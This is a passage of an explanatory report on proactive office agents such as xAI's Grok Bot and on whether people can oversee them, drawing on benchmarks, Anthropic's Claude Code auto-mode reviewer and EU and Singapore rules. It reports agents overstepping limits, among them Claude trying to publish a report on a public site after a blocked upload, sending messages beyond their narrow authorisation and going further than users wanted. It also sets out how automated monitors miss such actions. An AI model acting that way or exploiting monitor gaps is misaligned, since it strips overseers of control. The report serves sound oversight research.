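| Gemini 3 Flash | 19.1% | 67.1% | 42.1% |
| GPT-5 | 28.1% | 70.2% | 37.4% |

GPT-5 made more than twice as many proposals as Claude but completed fewer tasks. In the worked example, Claude's proposals would have gained nearly 6 points each, while acting on all of them without asking would have lost about a point each. An assistant that could identify its surest guesses might still do better by acting on those.

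An assistant can offer useful help and then do the work badly. Claude completed 60.8% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but completed only 18.2% in all four. A user who accepts an offer because the same kind of job went well yesterday may therefore get a worse result today.

Some proposals also came too early. The assistant could read a whole email when the simulated user had seen only a short notification, so the user sometimes ignored the proposal and went to read the email first. With Claude, this happened to about 18% of proposals. A Bot could reduce the problem by explaining what it has found, because a question like "Shall I book Thursday?" is hard to answer for someone who hasn't seen the invitation.

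### What people judged acceptable

*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these tests, gave ten models 400 scenarios involving email, calendars, chat and payments. The models could observe, alert the user, prepare an action or carry one out, much like the four steps from noticing to acting. Twenty human annotators judged whether each of 8,000 responses was useful, well timed and within the assistant's authority.

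The five commercial models did as follows, with every figure a percentage of that model's responses:

| Model | Took no action | Too early | Went too far | Acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1 | 10.5 | 7.0 | 72.9 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8 | 10.9 | 8.4 | 69.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 3.6 | 21.4 | 14.6 | 65.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9 | 27.6 | 19.3 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.5 | 26.3 | 14.8 | 51.8 |

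The two best models held back far more often than the others. Across all ten models, 61.2% of the responses that annotators rejected were too early, went too far or both. Grok 4.7, xAI's model, hardly ever stayed silent when it should have helped, but it stepped in too early about twice as often as the two best models.

Staying silent can still involve work. Gemini 3.8 Flash looked through a lot of material before deciding to leave the user alone. Annotators accepted 59.0% of alerts from models that had opened a file or database record, compared with 40.8% of the rest. This doesn't prove that reading led to better alerts, but it is sensible to expect a Bot to read the relevant records before it interrupts anyone.

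HALO also includes cases that Horvitz's simple rule doesn't cover, where a user wants something done but has authorised only a narrow version of it. In one family scenario, the assistant had permission to send a message containing just the words "kitchen sneakers". One model sent exactly that, and the annotator accepted it. Claude Opus 5.5 read the same restriction but added a name, a location and a request about Saturday morning, and the annotator decided it had gone too far.

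These scores depend partly on the annotators' taste. Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had similar backgrounds. The scenarios were also artificial. Pei and colleagues reset the scenario before each response, so the test couldn't measure how someone would feel after repeated unwanted alerts.

### How people react to unrequested help

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) looked at reactions over a longer period. Thirty students and professionals familiar with AI agents saw 14 scenarios, including four logs of an assistant's behaviour over a simulated week. In many questions, participants chose between two assistants that differed in a controlled way, such as one that did correct work but ignored the user's wishes and one that respected those wishes but needed correcting.

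Timing made a large difference to whether participants accepted help. They accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time when it competed with what the user was already doing, but accepted help prepared overnight 97.8% of the time, even though it needed correcting in the morning. Even when help would take ten minutes to review and wouldn't interfere with other work, 64.4% preferred to have it done overnight.

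This is encouraging for Grok Bot's overnight drafts. It also suggests that how much an offer bothers people depends heavily on when it arrives. A primary Bot that collected its less urgent suggestions into one morning message might annoy people much less than one that sent each suggestion immediately.

The study also tested what happens when an assistant stops asking. In one scenario, a user taking a language class tells the assistant to always get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. On the second day it asks, and the user agrees. On the fourth day it adds a session and a reminder without asking. The time is free and the session is suitable, so the assistant's only mistake is not asking first.

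Participants' trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when an assistant went from respecting the user's wishes to ignoring them, but rose by only 1.27 points when it changed back. In logs where the assistant behaved well, slipped once and then behaved well again, average trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43. One participant saw no major harm in the outcome but said "my trust declined because it handled things differently from what was requested".

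The worked example leaves this drawback out, because it counts an unrequested action as a gain of 10 whenever the user wanted the task. A user who had asked the assistant to check first might value the same action much less. If it were worth only 7, offering would be better than acting, no matter how certain the assistant was that the user wanted the task.

Oh and colleagues also ran 23 combinations of models and agent software through simulations lasting several days. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it went exactly as far as the user wanted only 52.4% of the time. Language model judges still rated it highly for being understandable and competent. A company that uses models to grade its agents could therefore miss behaviour that would upset its customers.

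The human study measured opinions about scenarios, so it can't show whether proactive help saves time. That takes an experiment in which people do real tasks. *Need Help?* (2024) sets out such a study, with controls, for a programming assistant, and its outcomes include productivity and the user's experience. *Codellaborator*, the experimental assistant in *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), takes account of what a programmer is working on before it sends a notification. Office work would need a separate trial, since the good times to interrupt someone handling invoices may be different.

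### What the results mean for Grok Bot

xAI doesn't appear to have published any accuracy figures for Grok Bot's offers, and none of these studies tested the product. Grok 4.7's score in HALO isn't a substitute, because Grok Bot may use a different model. xAI may also have given it instructions that make it more cautious, and its memory of a user could make its guesses better or worse.

The research gives customers reason to expect some unwanted offers, since every test that measured them found many, including with recent models. It also supports continuing to require approval for anything hard to undo. But it can't be used to predict how many of a Bot's offers will be useful, partly because the tests contain far more situations that call for help than an ordinary inbox does.

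Suppose a primary Bot looks through 200 emails and calendar entries a day, and five of them need something that the user has missed. If the Bot catches four of the five and wrongly flags 5% of the other 195, it would make about 14 offers a day, about ten of them useless. In the original worked example, these offers would be barely worth making, with a gain of less than a point each. For the user who is concentrating on something else, each would lose more than 3 points.

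*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends counting false interventions per hour, because when needs are rare, even an assistant that never speaks can have excellent accuracy. The survey also warns against relying on acceptance rates, which may be high because a company picked easy users or made accepting the default. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) adds that developers should report what their agent watched, how often it chose to stay silent and whether feedback changed its later behaviour. xAI could publish all of this without revealing any customer's messages.

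Until it does, a customer could run a two-week trial in which a few employees note whether they wanted each task the Bot offered to do, whether the offer came at a bad time, and which tasks the Bot missed. They should record an offer as wanted only if they would have been glad to have the task done, since people sometimes accept offers just to clear them away. The company should keep separate figures for each kind of task, because a Bot that is right nine times out of ten about which customers need a reply may be much worse at noticing when a price list is out of date.

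## Whether people can oversee agents that start their own work

Overseeing a Bot doesn't require watching every click. A salesperson has real control over a Bot that answers customers if they can understand what it plans to do, stop it before it does harm, and correct it afterwards. The case that Grok Bot leaves people with this control rests on four premises:

1. Consequential actions reach a person before they happen.
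2. That person understands what the Bot wants to do.
3. They judge the request with care.
4. If they refuse or stay silent, the Bot doesn't act.

A bad action can get through if any one of these steps fails, so steps that each work fairly well may together give weak protection. If each step worked nine times out of ten, independently of the others, about a third of bad actions would still go ahead.

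xAI's documentation describes what should happen at each step, but the company doesn't appear to have published measurements of how well the steps work. The best figures come from coding agents, whose developers have studied users' approvals closely. Because they concern other products and a different kind of work, they can show where to expect trouble, but not how often Grok Bot's users will run into it.

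### Which actions reach a person

By default, an email from the salesperson's account waits for them to send it. A change to a sales record reaches them only if Auto Review requests their approval, so human oversight of those changes depends on a model's judgment.

The closest well-documented relative of Auto Review is auto mode in Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. There too, a second model checks the agent's actions. It blocks those it considers risky, and the agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) give results from several tests:

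| What the automated reviewer had to catch | Share it missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went further than users wanted | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to send data outside the company | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Attacks designed by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation | 7%, down from 12% before improvements |

The 52 real actions matter most here because they came from an agent that was trying to help and took too much initiative. The reviewer missed about nine of them, but the sample is small, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

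In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. One user had said "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, and the reviewer treated this as permission to overwrite the change's history. An office Bot could make the same mistake if it was told to "sort out the Acme account" and gave Acme a discount. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* also warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous or it has too little information about the surroundings. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test that used only ambiguous cases and found a miss rate of 81%.

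A more cautious reviewer would miss fewer of these actions, but it would also stop more ordinary ones, and few people would put up with the extra interruptions for long. Claude Code's reviewer runs a quick filter, then a slower check of whatever the filter flags. On the 52 real actions, the quick filter alone missed only 6.6%. But it also stopped 8.5% of ordinary actions, or about 850 in a test of 10,000, while the two stages together stopped about 40.

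A better remedy is to leave fewer decisions to the model, for instance by giving the Bot read-only access to records that other people rely on.

Users also change which permission requests reach them. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 62% of Claude Code's users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Grok Bot's "Always allow" button similarly lets users avoid repeated questions. xAI caps these permissions at 20, after which each new one replaces the oldest, so a forgotten permission eventually lapses only if the user keeps granting new ones.

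### Whether the person understands the request

An email is easy to review because everything that matters is on the screen. In one of xAI's mock-ups, the draft card shows the sender, recipient, subject and full text of a message asking to move a meeting. Another mock-up in the same post shows a much less clear request in the sidebar, "Need your yes on the Friday all-hands deck." The user would have to open the chat to find out whether "yes" would approve the slides, send them to the whole company, or both.

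On a phone, users must tap an approval card to see the full request and all its buttons. Someone answering between meetings may decide from the short version, although xAI tells users to review the target, scope and values first.

OpenAI has seen the same problem with Codex, its coding agent. Users approve commands without fully understanding the consequences, which OpenAI attributes to lack of expertise, fatigue or both. A sizable minority of its internal users had allowed every command that begins with "python", which covers almost anything a program can do.

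An approval is informative only if the reviewer could have recognised a mistake. Office workers are better placed than programmers to do this for some tasks. A salesperson will notice a wrong price in an email faster than most programmers could work out what an unfamiliar command does. But office workers may be no better at judging a change to file permissions or a formula that updates 4,000 customer records.

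Explanations help, but they come from the agent under review and may be wrong. Tencent, the Chinese technology company, tries to address this in its coding agent CodeBuddy by showing a plain-language explanation beside the exact command. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes CodeBuddy proposing a database backup and explaining where the file will go and that the original database won't change. A reviewer who can read the command can check that explanation, but a beginner still has to trust it.

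For office work, evidence from the original source is more useful than a longer explanation. xAI suggests asking for links, screenshots or a short log of actions. If the Bot flags a customer's price as out of date, the salesperson can check the claim in a few seconds with a link to the current price list, but not with a confident paragraph about why the price is wrong.

### How carefully people judge requests

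People who see many similar requests tend to stop reading them properly, a problem known as approval fatigue. Automation bias is the related tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over one's own judgment. Both can lead people to approve requests out of habit.

Users of Claude Code accepted 93% of permission prompts in Anthropic's earlier count and 97% in its August 2026 count. These rates alone are weak evidence of how carefully people review prompts, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve most of them too. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which is more suggestive. They may read plans more carefully, or plans may contain more to disagree with.

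Anthropic tested people's attention more directly by hiring 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command, which would never run even if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

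The automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, and testers caught six that it had allowed. Because the testers approved almost everything, requiring approval from both the reviewer and the tester would have raised the share of blocked commands only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

These testers worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to care than someone whose customer is about to get an email. Anthropic also published the result while arguing for auto mode. But the commands were clearly dangerous, so the testers' poor performance is hard to explain as a reasonable difference of opinion.

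Evidence from real work supports the same conclusion, but more weakly. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and people who approve actions by hand may be doing riskier work.

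Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that as Claude Code users gained experience, they interrupted the agent more often, from about 5% of turns to about 9%. They also let it run without any manual approval in more sessions, from about 20% to over 40%. Part of the second increase may come from users changing a default they never liked, since Claude Code originally required approval for every action.

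The rise in interruptions is a good sign, because it suggests that many experienced users were still paying attention and had switched from approving each step to intervening when something looked wrong. But users can only intervene this way while they are watching, as when a programmer sees an agent start editing the wrong file. A salesperson who is asleep can't interrupt a routine that runs overnight.

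xAI's own staff describe a similar change. The operations employee in the August launch post who stopped checking her Bots every 15 minutes said they had asked her why she had so many questions. It is a funny story, but an agent that questions its supervisor's checking could also discourage a less confident employee from doing it.

Grok Bot may cause less fatigue than the coding agents in these studies, because most of its actions don't produce a card. Someone who sees three cards a day would take more than two weeks to reach 50. Drafts could be more tiring than cards. In another of xAI's mock-ups, a Bot tells the user that eight introductions are ready to send. A user who finds nothing wrong with the first four may hardly read the other four.

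### Whether refusal or silence stops the Bot

Grok Bot's documented rules are strongest here, because a denied action doesn't go ahead and an unanswered card from background work expires.

An agent can still pursue the same goal in another way. Inside Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do. After a block, Claude Code also tells the agent to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it hands the decision back to a person, or ends the session if it is running where nobody can answer.

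xAI documents no comparable count for Grok Bot. A salesperson who refuses an email because the customer has asked not to be contacted should therefore explain this to the Bot, in case it tries a phone call next. They should state it as a firm limit, because any new message from the user also lets the Bot raise the refused action again.

Stopping one Bot may not stop work it has already handed to another. The user has to stop the second Bot as well. This is easy with two Bots, but it would take the Reddit user with 21 some time, because they would first have to work out which one was doing the work.

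Not responding to a Bot stops an action that is waiting on an approval card or a draft. It is a weaker safeguard against the Bot's other actions, because xAI has published no rule for unanswered offers and some Team Bots may run without Auto Review.

### xAI's case for supervising less

xAI's designers faced the problem of attention when they decided how to show the Bot's computer. According to the xAI design post from September, they tried a floating window, a view beside the chat, a pop-up and a full-screen view. The side-by-side view kept the work visible and encouraged people to watch it. In general, the more prominent the computer was, the more the product encouraged supervision. The designers decided to make it less prominent.

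In the final design, an icon turns purple while the computer is active. The user can open a side panel to follow the work or take over the full screen when the Bot needs help. The designers judged features by whether they helped people delegate or gave them another thing to manage, and concluded that "the interface should ask less of the person".

The designers made a similar choice about progress reports. When they showed a short description of the Bot's current action, people wanted to see the other steps as well. User research suggested that people mainly wanted reassurance that the Bot was still working and on the right track. The designers provided this first through the movement of the Bot's avatar, and users can hover over the avatar to see the current action.

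The avatar can show that a Bot is working, but not that it is doing the task correctly. A Bot looks equally busy whether it is updating the right customer's record or the wrong one. People who asked for more detail may have wanted to check the Bot's work, which the final design makes a little harder.

In its help pages, xAI tells users to review the details of each request, write narrow rules, begin with read-only tasks and regularly check their connected apps and active routines. Users can follow this advice by paying attention at particular moments, without watching the Bot's screen. The designers removed the encouragement to watch the work as it happens, but someone who hasn't followed the work knows less about it when the card arrives.

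The sales employee who welcomed not having to review his Bot's work had shown it the workflow once and said he would "fully trust it to run forever". That is hard to reconcile with xAI's own guide, which treats a workflow learned from one demonstration as a draft. Customers should follow the guide's advice to add rules for failures, try the workflow on a safe example, and test it again whenever a website or file format changes.

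The designers' approach has a good defence, though. Nobody can watch everything that several Bots do around the clock, and a person who tries will probably stop paying attention. It may be better to let an automated check handle routine actions and show people only the exceptions. Singapore's IMDA partly agrees, since it considers continuous human oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale.

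Suppose a Bot takes 200 actions a day that need checking, and its user would object to two of them. At Claude Code's error rates, the user would get about 19 requests a day if they saw everything the quick filter flagged, but two or three if they saw only what the slower check also flagged as risky.

On average, the longer list would contain 1.87 of the two bad actions and the shorter list 1.66. The user would still stop more bad actions with the shorter list if it made them at least an eighth more likely to recognise each one. That seems quite achievable, given how far the testers' performance fell over a long session. The rates come from coding and from separate tests, so the result is only a rough guide for office work.

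Under review by exception, users never see the actions that the automated check wrongly allowed, so reading more carefully can't help them catch those mistakes. If nothing seems to go wrong, they can't tell whether the check is excellent or its mistakes just haven't been found yet. A company should therefore also review a random sample of the actions that nobody had to approve. Even if a sample of 50 contained no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

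That sampling is the main thing missing from xAI's case for asking less of people. An office that had it could reasonably stop watching routine work and spend the time saved on unusual cases. Without it, the user's growing trust depends mostly on the mistakes they happen to notice.

### When the Bot chose the task

All of these problems can affect work that a person requested. They are harder to deal with when the Bot found the task itself.

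Someone who makes a request already has an idea of what a good result looks like. A salesperson who asks for a reply to Acme knows why the customer wrote and roughly what the answer should be. If the Bot offers to "rescue the Acme deal", the offer already assumes a problem. The salesperson may improve the wording of the rescue email without checking whether the deal is in trouble or the customer is just on holiday.

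Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which is somewhat encouraging because an agent's offer to do work is more like a plan than a single command. But those users had usually set the goal themselves, so they could compare the plan with it.

The reviewer may also lack context that the Bot has. A primary Bot might combine an old email, a calendar entry and something in its memory, then send a one-line offer. A salesperson reviewing the offer would have to work out the reasons behind it, and when busy may assume that the Bot has read everything relevant.

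Automated reviewers have a similar difficulty. For a task the Bot found, the user may have written only "yes". Claude Code's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's own words so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. Adding those words and the results of the agent's actions made the reviewer worse at catching unwanted initiative.

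A reviewer built like this would see the salesperson's "yes" but not the offer it answered. If it could also see the offer, it would have to rely on the wording of the agent it was supposed to check. xAI hasn't explained how Auto Review handles this. It would help to use Anthropic's default, which treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that default, the question "Can we fix this?" doesn't give the agent permission to start.

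Passing a task to another agent can hide who chose it. In Claude Code, the second agent receives the first one's instruction as if it were a message from the user, so the task looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, when the reviewer can still see that an agent chose it, and checks again when the results come back. xAI's guide to approvals mentions no special check on handoffs between Bots. If the launch Bot decides that a customer needs a refund and tells the finance Bot to issue it, the finance Bot's reviewer needs to know that no person asked for the refund.

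Finally, people can judge only the offers they see. Suppose a primary Bot finds five customers who need replies but misses a sixth. The salesperson can refuse any of the five offers, but that won't reveal the sixth customer. The Bot could have a perfect approval record and still keep overlooking one kind of customer.

The risk grows if people stop looking for work themselves. A salesperson who used to read the whole inbox might come to rely on the Bot's morning suggestions. For the first few months, they would probably notice if it missed something, because they would still know the customers well. A new employee who had always worked from the Bot's suggestions would have much less to compare them with.

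Human assistants also choose what to bring to a manager's attention, and most managers don't see this as a loss of control. But managers can usually learn what was left out in other ways, such as from colleagues, and they can hold the assistant responsible for a poor decision. A company can check a Bot in a similar way by having someone read part of the inbox each week and list the important tasks before looking at the Bot's offers. Any task the Bot missed will then appear on that person's list, whereas approval cards could never have revealed it.

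### What the EU and Singapore ask of companies

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override the system's output and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers, the organisations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

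An ordinary office agent doesn't fall under Article 14, because drafting emails and updating sales records aren't high-risk uses. Recruitment is on the Act's high-risk list, as are credit scoring and some kinds of worker management, so a Bot that filters job applications or ranks candidates would probably be covered. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. A company that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can also take on the provider's duties under Article 25, and xAI may not have met them.

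The Act originally set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 in areas such as recruitment. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them in those areas to 2 December 2027 at the latest. Companies planning a recruiting Bot should check the current text of the Act for the date that applies.

Singapore's framework covers far more agents but has less force. As *What is the New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI?* explains, Singapore launched it in January 2026 as a set of guidelines. IMDA addresses it to organisations that deploy agents, including ones they buy from another company. An office using Grok Bot in Singapore therefore falls within its scope, even if the Bot only handles invoices. Several of its recommendations bear directly on Grok Bot:

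| IMDA's recommendation | What Grok Bot provides | What the company still has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Require approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, such as sending messages and paying | Drafts and order cards that wait for a person | Users can turn off drafts, and a saved card can work at a website's checkout without separate approval |
| Keep requests short and clear, and show the risk | Approval cards with the proposed operation, some with warnings | The full request may need a tap on a phone |
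| Deny actions when the people who should approve them are unreachable | Expiring cards for background work | Some Team Bots can run without Auto Review unless the company enforces it |
| Prefer fixed limits to instructions for higher-risk actions | App restrictions and, for Enterprise customers, network controls | Limits on offers and on messages between Bots depend on instructions |

IMDA also recommends training reviewers to recognise common failures and making sure they know the subject. For especially risky actions, it suggests companies could ask reviewers for a written reason before they approve or refuse. That would be excessive for routine emails but sensible for a large refund, because reviewers who have to explain a decision must at least understand what they are deciding.

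IMDA suggests checking whether oversight is working by tracking how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate or very fast responses may mean that people are approving actions without reading them. Neither measure is conclusive, since a good Bot would also produce few rejections, and a short email is quick to read. Grok Bot's Enterprise records show whether a member allowed or refused an action, so a company could calculate each person's rejection rate, but it would need another way to count the drafts that people corrected before sending.

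A company could also repeat Anthropic's experiment on a small scale. It could tell staff that it will sometimes test their reviews, then occasionally add an obviously wrong draft, addressed to a test account so that sending it would do no harm. If most people send the draft, the company knows to improve its approval step before a real customer gets the wrong price.
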